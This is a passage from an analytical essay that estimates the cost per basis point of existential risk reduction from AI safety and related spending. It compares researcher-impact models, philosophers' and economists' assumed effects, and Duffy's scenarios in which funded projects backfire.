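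$1.85 billion spread over 2,000 people is about $930,000 each, six times the top of Sempere's range. Much of that money pays for things other than salaries, and for people the field has not yet hired. But costs per researcher are probably rising too, since Coefficient Giving encourages organizations to ask for more computing power and for salaries high enough to compete for the best people. Sempere warned that his benchmark would need to be updated or dropped if a billionaire funded all plausible technical research, and the field may be getting closer to that point.

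### The average researcher and the next one

All the prices so far are averages over everyone in the field, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. One version of the calculation in Jordan Taylor's *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* (2022) gave the field a 10% chance of averting disaster if AI systems would otherwise be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and then divided by the expected number of researchers. A reader objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would, so the next person must add less than the average person has. The reader suggested assuming instead that each doubling of the field's cumulative effort removes a fixed share of the risk, perhaps 5 to 10%. Taylor agreed and added a correction for diminishing returns.

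A group of simple models from 2023, which count in microdooms, includes one that builds diminishing returns in from the start. The risk removed grows with the logarithm of the workforce:

risk removed = *R* × ln(1 + *n*) / ln(1 + *M*)

Here *n* is the number of people in the field, *M* is the size of an ideal workforce and *R* is the risk that the ideal workforce would remove. With 350 people, an ideal of 100,000 and 20 percentage points of removable risk, one more career averts 49 microdooms, or about half a basis point. The ideal size matters surprisingly little, since raising it to 10 million only lowers the result to 35 microdooms.

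The same formula implies that the first 350 people had already removed about 10 percentage points of risk. Taken literally, it also implies that the first person to work on AI safety removed 1.2 points and the first ten together removed 4.2. The table shows the model's results for the larger workforces of 2025 and 2026, assuming each career costs $500,000 (five years at $100,000 a year).

| People in the field | Risk already removed | Average per person | Next person | Cost per bp for the next person |
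|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 points | 291 microdooms | 49 microdooms | $1.0 million |
| 1,100 | 12.2 points | 111 microdooms | 16 microdooms | $3.2 million |
| 2,000 | 13.2 points | 66 microdooms | 9 microdooms | $5.8 million |

On this curve, the average person has done six to eight times as much as the next person will. Applying the same correction to Sempere's model, with a field of about 1,700 people, raises his median price from $26.7 million to about $200 million, and the price based on the expected effect from $7.4 million to about $55 million.

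The low prices in the table also depend on the field having removed more than 10 percentage points of risk, at least five times Sempere's upper limit. If 1,100 people had removed 2 points, the next career would avert 2.6 microdooms instead of 16, and averting a basis point of risk would cost $19 million.

Using the field's actual budget raises the cost per basis point again. On a logarithmic curve, doubling the number of people halves what the next person adds, but it also halves the budget per person, so the cost depends only on total spending. If a five-year career takes an average share of the budget, averting the next basis point of risk costs $16 million at the 2025 rate of spending and $53 million at the 2026 rate.

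The suggestion made to Taylor gives an even higher cost. Doubling the field's effort for five years at the 2026 rate would cost about $9.3 billion. If that removed 5 to 10% of a 10% risk, each basis point would cost between $93 million and $185 million. Zhang's $100 million falls within this range, but that does little to confirm his figure because the 5 to 10% is also a guess.

Another reader doubted that any fixed curve could describe the field. Someone might think that Chris Olah, who researches the inner workings of neural networks, is 100 times better than everyone else in AI safety, and still expect him to fail alone where an organization like Anthropic might succeed. In that case returns would increase for a while before diminishing, and the next person could matter more than the average person so far. The simplest of the 2023 models has no diminishing returns. It assumes that growing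 the field from 350 to 10,000 people would remove 10 percentage points of risk, with each added person removing the same amount, which gives 10 microdooms per career.

### Unequal researchers

The last of the 2023 models accounts for differences in impact between researchers. It assumes that 350 people have removed 10 percentage points of risk and that their impact follows a Pareto distribution, with a tenth of them responsible for nine-tenths of the effect. The mean is 286 microdooms averted per person, but the median is only 31, and even someone at the 90th percentile averts less than the mean, at 269. At $500,000 per career, averting a basis point of risk costs about $175,000 at the mean and $1.6 million at the median.

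Taylor argued that people who don't yet know how good they will be should use the mean, since they are like a random draw from the field. The same reasoning works for a donor who funds hundreds of researchers but can't rank them. A donor who funds one person has a more than 90% chance of getting less than the mean, and a small chance of getting vastly more. If the donor could reliably pick people from the top tenth, they would avert an average of about 2,570 microdooms (26 bp) each.

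The real distribution may be less extreme. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* cites a 1989 study of Norwegian universities in which the most productive fifth of tenured staff produced half the output. But academic output is a poor measure of risk averted, and a few results could matter far more than all the rest.

### Checking the total

The career calculator also uses the reader's suggestion, and assumes by default that each doubling of research effort lowers the risk by 5%. Its author writes that nobody has measured this number and adds, "I'll have to make it up". The number almost entirely determines whether the estimated reduction in risk from the field's 1,100 people is 0.03 or 3 percentage points.

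The starting level of risk was also wrong. The calculator used 0.75%, which its author attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety, until a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. With the original inputs, and a 70% discount because someone equally good might otherwise take the job, a career averts a few hundredths of a microdoom. The correction raises that 33-fold, to around one microdoom. The author left the article unchanged and now endorses it only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply.

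The next table compares the estimates using the same cost of $100,000 per person-year. It assumes five years of work where the source gives no figure.

| Estimate | Risk the field removes | Person-years | Average cost per bp |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 post, low | 1 bp | 200,000 | $20 billion |
| Career calculator, low | 3 bp | 5,500 | $183 million |
| Sempere, mean effect | 59 bp | 7,900 | $13 million |
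| April 2026 post, middle | 250 bp | 12,500 | $5 million |
| Career calculator, high | 300 bp | 5,500 | $1.8 million |
| 2023 Pareto model | 1,000 bp | 1,750 | $175,000 |

The highest cost estimate is more than 100,000 times the lowest. Better staffing data would narrow the range of person-years, but not the range of guesses about risk removed, which differ by a factor of 1,000.

Even a correct total would be hard to divide, because donors pay for only part of the work. In one count of 954 AI safety papers in 2026, only 150 had a dedicated safety organization or funder behind them. Papers are surely not a fair measure of who reduced the risk, but if they were, dividing the whole effect by philanthropic spending alone would make donors look about six times as effective as they are.

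Contributions also depend on one another. Suppose a grant pays for a new safety test, a laboratory adopts it, and a government requires it. Together they avert 3 bp, none of which would have been averted if any of them had stayed out. Each can truthfully claim all 3 bp, for a total of 9. Sempere would ideally use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each party adds over every order in which they could have joined. Here that gives each party 1 bp. Because Shapley values are impossible to calculate for existential risk, he suggests lowering an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that success requires. But for a donor deciding on the grant, the relevant figure is 3 bp if the laboratory and the government are sure to do their part, and zero if they are sure not to.

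We also couldn't determine the field's total effect by waiting to see whether humanity survives. Suppose the risk today is 10%. The field may have reduced it from 12%, or it may have been 10% all along. Humanity has a 90% chance of survival in both cases, so we couldn't infer from the outcome which was true. Sempere points out that a randomized trial would need several copies of the world. He suggests that a fellowship could instead compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. That could show whether the fellowship produces more or better researchers, but someone would still have to guess how much risk each researcher removes.

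## Estimates in philosophy and economics that assume an effect of spending

Philosophers and economists who write about existential risk usually assume an effect of spending rather than try to measure it. They often choose a deliberately low effect and ask whether the spending would still be worthwhile. If a project is worthwhile with an effect of one in 100,000, it is also worthwhile with any larger effect, so nobody needs to know the true figure. This works well for judging whether to spend, but a figure chosen to be safely low isn't an estimate of what the money achieves.

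### One in 100,000 for $1 billion

In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) made the best-known assumption of this kind. They argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. To show this, they need at least one way of spending money that does much more good in the far future than malaria nets do now. One of their candidates is safety and policy work on superintelligent AI.

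"The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more. It supposes that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in risk of at least 0.001 percentage points (one in 100,000) per $1 billion, or at most $10 billion per basis point. The figure is for existential risk, because the paper counts any outcome as bad as extinction, including a permanent dictatorship that AI systems enforce.

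The first number has some support. Greaves and MacAskill cite two surveys with medians of 5%, put expert opinion at 1 to 10%, and then use a tenth of the low end, or 0.1%. They offer the 1% as their own judgment and give almost no support for it, writing that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They do point out how neglected the field was. Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation focusing on it, spent less than $30 million a year, so $1 billion would have paid for more than 30 years of its grants. Funders expect to give nearly twice that in 2026 alone. The 1% guess, made in 2021, may therefore be too high for the next billion dollars, which will go to a much better-funded field.

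They clearly intend the result as a lower bound, since they call it "highly conservative" and attach "at least" to every number. A lower bound is enough for their argument. At $4,000 a life, $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives. Even in their most restrictive case, with 10^14 people still to come, $100 spent on AI safety is worth 100 lives, so it would match nets even if the assumed effect were 4,000 times smaller. AI safety does worse than nets only when they combine that small future with a 0.001% risk of catastrophe and suppose that $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. Averting a basis point of existential risk would then cost $1 quadrillion. They consider that combination unreasonable, but admit that the question is contentious.

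Greaves and MacAskill's best evidence concerns asteroids, where each dollar reduces extinction risk by far less. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012 and had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an asteroid ten kilometers wide would have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, and that spotting it in time would cut that chance by a twentieth. On their figures, the survey reduced extinction risk at a cost of about $20 trillion per basis point. Finding the remaining large asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion. Since the chance of such a collision in the next 100 years is one in 150 million, that would be $36 quadrillion per basis point. On their assumptions, spending on AI is 2,000 times more cost-effective than the original survey, though the evidence for the AI estimate is far weaker.

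### One in 50 trillion for $1 million

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, assumes an effect far smaller still. He asks whether work on the far future can beat ordinary public health spending if our influence fades over time, and he chooses numbers that favor public health. His example is a $1 million grant for reducing existential risk, such as research on new pathogens. He starts by supposing that if all of humanity did nothing else for the next thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving them by at least one percentage point. He then works out what share of that effort $1 million can buy:

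- Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year put in 10^13 hours a year, or 10^16 hours in a thousand years.
- $1 million pays ten people for a year, which is 20,000 hours.
- 20,000 hours is 2 × 10^-12 of the total.
- The same share of one percentage point is 2 × 10^-14, or one in 50 trillion.

At this rate, averting a basis point of existential risk costs $5 quadrillion, 50 million times Zhang's $100 million. Tarsney calls the assumption "almost certainly far too pessimistic". It gives every hour of work the same effect, although the first efforts should achieve the most, and work done 500 years from now cannot prevent a catastrophe next century. He thinks raising the assumed effect by several orders of magnitude would be justifiable. His calculation also values every worker in the world at $100,000 a year, a total several times the world economy's annual output.

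The figure also suits AI poorly because AI systems that had replaced humanity might satisfy the outcome Tarsney wants to secure, which is that an intelligent civilization still exists in the part of the universe we can reach.

In Tarsney's models, the value of the grant rises in direct proportion to the assumed effect. If that effect is one in 50 trillion, the grant beats public health spending if humanity eventually settles other stars and the yearly chance of a later event undoing the grant's benefit is below about one in 7,400. If humanity stays on Earth, that chance has to be below about one in 83 million. Tarsney also tries a less cautious version, in which $1 million buys a one-in-10-billion reduction in risk and a future civilization on Earth produces 100 times as much value as today's. The grant then beats public health spending as long as the yearly chance is below 0.6%.

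The less cautious effect is still $1 trillion per basis point. For comparison, Tarsney cites a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, or $1 billion per basis point. That is five million times cheaper than Tarsney's more cautious assumption, and he warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously.

### A year of GDP for a quarter of a percentage point

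In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much Americans should pay to lower their own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, without counting the far future. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

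In his model, the risk of extinction arrives once, at the end of a period of *T* years, and depends on spending per person, *x*:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*Nx*)

The first term is the risk that no amount of money can remove. The second is the removable risk, which shrinks exponentially as *N* people each spend *x*, at a rate set by α. Jones calculates α from ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year of GDP would eliminate, so that α*N* = −*T* ln(1 − ξ).

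| Parameter | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀, risk with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ, share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| ξ, share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| *T*, years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

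The baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that a year's GDP would remove half of that half. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes this as a cut from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would bring the risk to 0.625%, and no sum could bring it below 0.5%. He also equates a third of 1% of GDP with $100 billion, so a year's GDP is about $30 trillion. Spending that much to remove 25 basis points costs an average of $1.2 trillion per basis point. The first basis point costs less, about $870 billion, because the earliest spending reduces risk the most per dollar.

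Jones nevertheless concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, because American regulators value a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. In the baseline, he finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He has no evidence on what a year's GDP would achieve, so he runs 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges in the table. The best share to spend averages 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It is at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

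These results appear inconsistent with the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years of GDP. Yet Jones calculates that people would pay only 0.6 of a year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk, and this program would eliminate two-thirds of it. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures spending as a share of ten years' output but the value of a life in single years of consumption, so it counts ten years of spending as one.

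If we count all ten years, the first dollar returns about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend at the baseline is zero. A rougher calculation leads to the same conclusion. If we value each of 330 million American lives at $10 million, averting one basis point of extinction risk is worth about $330 billion, but averting the first basis point costs $870 billion.

Spending 1% of GDP a year is then justified only if the starting risk is at least about 2.6%, instead of 1%. Many experts would accept that, since the median answer in the best-known survey of AI researchers was 5%. At 5%, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. When Jones also gives weight to one future generation the size of today's population, optimal spending in the corrected model is nearly 3% of GDP even at a 1% risk. His conclusion may well be right, but at more than $1 trillion per basis point,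 the benefit to living Americans is smaller than the cost.

### Packages for governments

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also use official values of life, but they assume that each dollar averts much more risk. They propose that the American government fund a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They assume that the package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points (10 basis points), which works out to $40 billion per basis point. They consider 0.5 percentage points a better guess, which works out to $8 billion per basis point.

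They defend the lower figure by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours in 2025, differing only in the things we are uncertain about. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this a low bar. It may be, but the thought experiment only restates the assumption in a form that is easier to judge. They use Toby Ord's estimates to put the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade at about 1.85%. The package would therefore have to remove about a twentieth of that risk to reach the lower figure, and more than a quarter to reach their better guess.

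Under their definition, a global catastrophe kills at least five billion people, and humanity could recover from many such events. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next 100 years at 5% but the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%. Each basis point of global catastrophe risk from nuclear war may therefore include only a fiftieth of a basis point of existential risk. For AI, the two risks are probably much closer.

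The package passes their cost-benefit test even on cautious assumptions. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $646 billion if each is valued at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and the total is discounted at 7% a year for ten years. The government could therefore spend about $65 billion per basis point of risk reduction, which is more than the package costs per basis point but far less than the price in Jones's baseline.

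AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. Most of the rest would go to vaccines, protective equipment, and a network that monitors water for new pathogens. Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the reduction comes from each part. If the AI work produced a tenth of the 10 bp reduction, it would cost $10 billion per basis point, the same as in Greaves and MacAskill.

Their prices are low compared with an earlier estimate for biosecurity. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) assumed that spending $250 billion on strengthening health systems would remove at least 1% of the risk of extinction from a pandemic over the next century. Their three methods put that risk anywhere from one in 600,000 to one in 50, so the price ranges from $125 billion to $1.5 quadrillion per basis point. Greaves and MacAskill average the two methods that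 gave the lower risks and use one in 22,000, which makes the price $55 trillion. They also note that $250 billion is at the extreme upper end of the expected cost, and that the money would pay for broad improvements in health care instead of measures aimed at preventing extinction.

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, adapted this assumption to extinction from any cause. He supposed a risk of 1% this century and a project that removes a hundredth of it for $1 billion a year, or one basis point for $100 billion over the century. He thought his inputs were conservative by the standards of people concerned with the far future, and several of his readers agreed. One of them had worked on a model in which 10,000 researchers removed a percentage point of risk in ten years, at a cost of £50 million per basis point. This reader now thought the cost should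 be at least ten times higher, and admitted that the team had pulled the effect "from the air".

### Why donors' prices are so much lower

Another of Lewis's readers put the chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years at 10% and supposed that an extra $1 billion of safety research would remove a hundredth of that risk, though the reader was "probably not quite as optimistic" in reality. These assumptions imply a reduction of 10 basis points per $1 billion, or $100 million per basis point, which is exactly the donors' usual figure. Greaves and MacAskill also assume that $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk. Their cost per basis point is 100 times higher only because they start from a risk of 0.1%.

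The table separates the starting risk from the assumed power of money to reduce it.

| Assumption | Risk before spending | Cost of removing 1% of that risk | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's reader, AI | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI | 0.1% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, better guess | 1.85% | $15 billion | $8 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, minimum | 1.85% | $74 billion | $40 billion |
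| Lewis, all causes | 1% | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Jones, AI | 1% | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, pandemics | 0.0045% | $250 billion | $55 trillion |

Greaves and MacAskill are cautious in their estimate of the risk, but not in their assumption about how much spending reduces it. If they had kept their assumed 1% reduction but applied it to the expert risk estimates they cite, which range from 1 to 10%, their price would have been $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. The low end matches Zhang's price, but this doesn't show that either price is right, since the 1% reduction is a guess.

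The higher prices come mostly from the scale and purpose of the spending. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the cost of upgrading health systems, and most of Shulman and Thornley's package would also help against ordinary pandemics. Shulman and Thornley argue that preventing another pandemic as bad as Covid-19 would be enough to justify the biological part. Dividing the whole cost by the reduction in catastrophic risk ignores these other benefits. Funding a few alignment researchers has few other benefits, so the comparison makes government programs look worse than they are.

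Jones's model is a poor guide to small sums for a different reason. He chose his curve to fit a guess about what $30 trillion would do, and it is nearly straight over the first few hundred billion dollars, so the first billion averts hardly more risk than the hundredth. If returns diminish faster than that, early money averts far more risk. Suppose that $30 trillion still removes 25 bp in total, but that each doubling of spending beyond the first $1 billion removes the same amount. Reaching $30 trillion takes about 15 doublings, so each removes about 1.7 bp, and the second billion dollars averts risk at a cost of around $600 million per basis point. The same guess about $30 trillion is therefore compatible with early spending costing $870 billion or $600 million per basis point, depending on the shape of the curve.

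Some people who work on AI risk deny that anyone believes even the $10 billion figure. In an online debate about whether it is fanatical to spend $1 billion on a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, one participant said they knew of nobody working to reduce the risk who thinks $1 billion would achieve so little. The participant named Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who are both extremely pessimistic about AI, as the only possible exceptions, but added "probably not even them".

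The objection is fair against anyone who mistakes the floor for a best guess, and Greaves and MacAskill would have no reason to dispute it. It is weaker as evidence that the true effect is larger. People who think $1 billion would barely change the risk have little reason to make a career of reducing it, so those who do are bound to be more hopeful. Published low estimates also put the effect below the floor. The cautious estimate in the April 2026 LessWrong post is $20 billion per basis point, twice Greaves and MacAskill's figure.

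Treating a lower bound as a best guess matters most when judging whether a gift is Pascalian. A low assumed effect makes the argument for giving more secure, because the conclusion holds even if money does very little, but it also makes the gift look more Pascalian. Tarsney worries that the choice could be "extremely Pascalian" if the chance is one in 50 trillion, and he is much less worried if $1 million buys a chance of one in 10 million. A critic who wants to call the gift Pascalian needs grounds for a tiny upper bound on the chance, but Tarsney, like Greaves and MacAskill, argues only for a lower bound.

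## What it means for money to make a difference

Every price in the earlier sections converts into a probability that money makes a difference, but "makes a difference" can mean two things. A grant can change how likely a catastrophe is, or it can be the reason a catastrophe didn't happen. Wearing a seat belt lowers a driver's risk of dying on every drive, but on almost every drive the driver would have survived without it. Similarly, a safety grant can be very likely to lower the risk of a catastrophe but have only a tiny chance of averting one.

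Suppose a grant has an 80% chance of producing a safety test that AI companies adopt, and that adopting it lowers existential risk by one in 100,000. The grant then has an 80% chance of lowering the risk and a one in 125,000 chance (80% of one in 100,000) of averting a catastrophe. These descriptions are equivalent for a donor who cares only about expected risk reduction, but not in an argument about Pascal's mugging. A critic who compares the grant to Pascal's mugging wants to know how likely the money is to avert a catastrophe, so a defender who replies that it would probably lower the risk hasn't addressed the objection.

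### Averting a catastrophe and causing one

In a hypothetical set of a million equally likely futures, an existential catastrophe happens in 100,000 if the donor keeps the money, so the risk is 10%. If the donor makes the grant, it averts the catastrophe in three of those 100,000 futures and causes a catastrophe in two of the other 900,000. The number of catastrophes falls from 100,000 to 99,999, an expected reduction of one in a million. In the remaining 999,995 futures, the grant doesn't change whether a catastrophe happens.

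If the grant costs $1 million, the gross price, which counts only the catastrophes it averts, is $33 million per basis point. The net price, which also counts the harm it does, is $100 million. A top-down estimate that leaves out harm, like Sempere's model of technical research, gives a gross price.

Net figures are also sensitive to small errors. If the chance of causing a catastrophe is three in a million instead of two, the grant achieves nothing in expectation, and at four in a million it does harm. If a grant has no chance of doing harm, a donor who misjudges its chance of success by half is still right that it helps.

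### Duffy's twelve scenarios

In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy kept these probabilities apart. She modeled projects that each spend $100 million on existential risk, and counted the benefits only over the next 120 to 180 years. Each project has four inputs:

- the chance that it changes the risk at all
- the chance that the change is a reduction, if there is one
- the size of the increase if the project backfires, as a fraction of the reduction it would have achieved by succeeding
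- the reduction if it succeeds, in basis points per $1 billion

| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Reduction if it succeeds (bp per $1B) | Expected reduction (bp per $1B) | Duffy's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | Extremely plausible |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | Extremely plausible |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | Plausible |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | Plausible |
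| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | Plausible |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | Possible |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | Possible |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | Possible |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | Possible |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | Implausible |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | Implausible |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | Implausible |

A backfire is 0.1 to 1 times as large as a success in scenarios 1, 2, 9 and 12, and 0.1 to 0.6 times as large in the other scenarios.

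Duffy rated each scenario by adding points for assumptions that favor the project. A high chance of having an effect, a high chance that the effect is good, and small backfires each add one point, and a large reduction in risk adds up to eight. She considers a scenario implausible if it scores six or more. The points for large reductions reflect expert opinion, since Duffy treats 50 to 150 basis points per $1 billion as outside the range that existential risk researchers give. Her colleague Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, puts that range at 0.1 to 10 basis points for an effective project. The ratings therefore measure how far a scenario departs from expert opinion, which nobody has checked against results.

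Zhang's rate of 10 basis points per $1 billion, or $100 million per basis point, is at the very top of the experts' range. It exceeds the expected reduction in every scenario that Duffy considers possible, though it is within the range for a successful project in scenarios 7 and 8. Once failures and backfires are counted, a donor can expect to pay more than $100 million per basis point, and about $286 million in scenario 8. Sempere's model of technical research implies a larger reduction per dollar than Zhang's rate, even after the correction for diminishing returns.

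Scenarios 3 and 4 differ only in the chance of backfire. If we treat Duffy's ranges as 90% intervals of lognormal distributions, we get her expected reductions almost exactly, so we can also work out how likely each $100 million project is to avert a catastrophe or cause one.

| | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lowering the risk | 49.5% | 81% |
| Chance of raising the risk | 40.5% | 9% |
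| Chance of no change | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of averting a catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 61,000 |
| Chance of causing a catastrophe | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Expected reduction | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 63,000 |

A project can therefore have an 81% chance of lowering existential risk but only a one-in-61,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. In scenario 4, every avoided backfire becomes a success, so making backfires less likely doubles the expected reduction in risk and cuts the chance of causing a catastrophe by more than three-quarters.

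Scenario 3 depends heavily on the assumption that backfires are small, averaging a little over a quarter the size of a success. If they were 22% larger than a success, the project would not reduce risk in expectation. Scenario 4 would still do so with backfires more than eight times the size of a success. Duffy acknowledges that three assumptions favor existential risk work: backfires are limited in size, every project has a positive expected effect, and every project has at least a 20% chance of changing the risk.

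### Donors who dislike failure

A donor who cares only about expected risk reduction would see scenario 3 as about half as good as scenario 4. Duffy also considers donors who particularly dislike spending money that achieves nothing or does harm. For these donors, it matters which event counts as making a difference.

Two of her methods count only the catastrophes that a project averts or causes. One ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and gives extra weight to the worst. The other gives outcomes extra weight according to how bad they are. Another method counts changes in the risk itself, so a project succeeds if it lowers the probability of catastrophe, whatever happens afterward.

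At its low setting, the ranking method describes someone who would rather save ten people for certain than take a chance of saving 1,000, unless that chance was at least 3%. Expected value requires only a 1% chance. The simplest curve that fits this preference counts a probability *p* of a benefit as *p*^1.31, which turns 3% into 1%. Smaller probabilities shrink much more, so one in 61,000 becomes about one in 1.9 million. A small probability of harm instead counts for about 1.31 times its actual size. On this curve, harm outweighs benefit by about a third in scenario 4. In scenario 3 it outweighs benefit by 11 to one, even though the project is four times as likely to avert a catastrophe as to cause one.

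Duffy's full model also includes catastrophes too small to threaten humanity's future, and including them makes the result for scenario 4 slightly positive. The table gives her results in healthy years of life per $1,000, after weighting for the donor's dislikes. The methods weight outcomes differently, so only the signs are comparable across rows. For scale, malaria nets score between 16 and 20 throughout.

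| What the donor dislikes | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 88 | 188 |
| Averting no catastrophe or causing one (by rank, low aversion) | −16 | 2 |
| Averting no catastrophe or causing one (by size, low aversion) | −6 | 32 |
| Leaving the risk unchanged or raising it (lower aversion) | 63 | 158 |
| Leaving the risk unchanged or raising it (higher aversion) | 25 | 126 |

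A donor who is even slightly averse to the possibility that their money averts no catastrophe should therefore prefer burning it to funding scenario 3, but one who is averse only to leaving the risk unchanged or raising it should fund scenario 3.

Projects with larger effects don't necessarily score better. Scenario 9 has four times the expected reduction of scenario 4, but it has an 80% chance of doing nothing and, if it does have an effect, a 45% chance of backfiring. It scores about −500 on both methods that count catastrophes, and about −400 with a higher aversion to raising the risk. Clatterbuck argues that projects with very large expected reductions can withstand a low chance of success and a fair chance of backfire, and that backfire matters most for projects with more realistic effects. This holds for a donor who maximizes expected value and is comparing the project with something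 else. In Duffy's scenarios, however, the backfires grow along with the successes, so a larger project is worse for a donor averse to harm. Scenario 12, with an expected reduction of 55 basis points per $1 billion, scores about −3,000.

Some donors worry more about the world's worst outcomes than about whether their own money makes a difference. This normally favors existential risk work, since extinction is among those outcomes. But if the donor is also strongly averse to raising the risk, the work still has negative value in the four scenarios with a 20% chance of any effect and a 45% chance of backfire.

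The stricter attitude, which counts only catastrophes averted, is hard to defend as a general rule. A commuter who followed it might leave a slightly uncomfortable seat belt unfastened, because on any one drive the belt will almost certainly achieve nothing. Duffy allows that a donor could quite reasonably call this attitude too risk-averse, and Clatterbuck said in 2024 that she had become less inclined toward it after briefly finding it plausible. But counting changes in the risk instead means treating a guaranteed reduction of one in 200 billion as a small but certain success, which can't capture the worry that a probability is too small to act on. A donor with that worry has to look at the chance of averting a catastrophe.

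### How the cross-cause model handles failure and harm

In 2023, Rethink Priorities also built the cross-cause model, an online tool for comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Rethink Priorities explains that the tool simulates a project 150,000 times, with success or failure drawn at random in each run. If the project has a 30% chance of failing, about 30% of the runs show no benefit. The average is the same as if every result were multiplied by 0.7, but users can also see how often the money is wasted.

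In most runs, a project on existential risk makes no difference, because either no catastrophe was coming or one happens anyway. In a few runs humanity survives because of the project, and in others the project backfires and causes extinction.

For a very large project on AI misalignment, the model's default values gave a 97.3% chance of no effect. If there was an effect, it had a 70% chance of being good, and a backfire was 30% as large as a success. The project therefore had a 1.9% chance of lowering the risk and a 0.8% chance of raising it. This is much more pessimistic than Duffy's report, where even the weakest $100 million project has an 11% chance of lowering the risk.

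These defaults imply a price of $133 million to $333 million per basis point of existential risk averted. Sempere describes them as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk, or 60 basis points, for $8 billion to $20 billion, plus some chance of a negative outcome, but incorrectly converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point.

Even the corrected price is right only if 0.6% is the average over all outcomes. If 0.6% is instead the reduction when the project succeeds, the high chance of no effect and the chance of backfire cut the expected reduction from 60 basis points to about one, and the price rises to between $8 billion and $20 billion per basis point. The model also measures effects as proportional reductions in yearly risk. If the 0.6% is a share of the risk rather than an absolute change, a starting risk of 10% makes either price ten times higher. The same default could therefore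 imply a price anywhere from $133 million to about $200 billion per basis point.

Rare successes and rarer backfires also make the model's averages unstable. In 150,000 runs, a project with the probabilities in scenario 3 would on average avert about 1.5 catastrophes and cause about 0.35. In roughly one such set of runs in 12, it would by chance cause more catastrophes than it averted, so a project that lowers risk in expectation would look harmful. When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, its average switched between positive and negative from one set of runs to the next and stabilized only after billions of simulations.

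Some of Duffy's scores may have the same problem. Scenario 7 has the same probabilities as scenario 4 and larger effects, yet it scores −16 on the ranking method. Scenario 10, which has even larger effects, scores about 400. This pattern is more likely due to a few unlucky draws than to anything about the projects.

More simulations cannot fix mistaken assumptions about how the inputs are related. The model draws each input independently, but backfires might be more likely in futures where humanity would have spread quickly through space. Rethink Priorities warns that the expected value of the work could then be massively negative.

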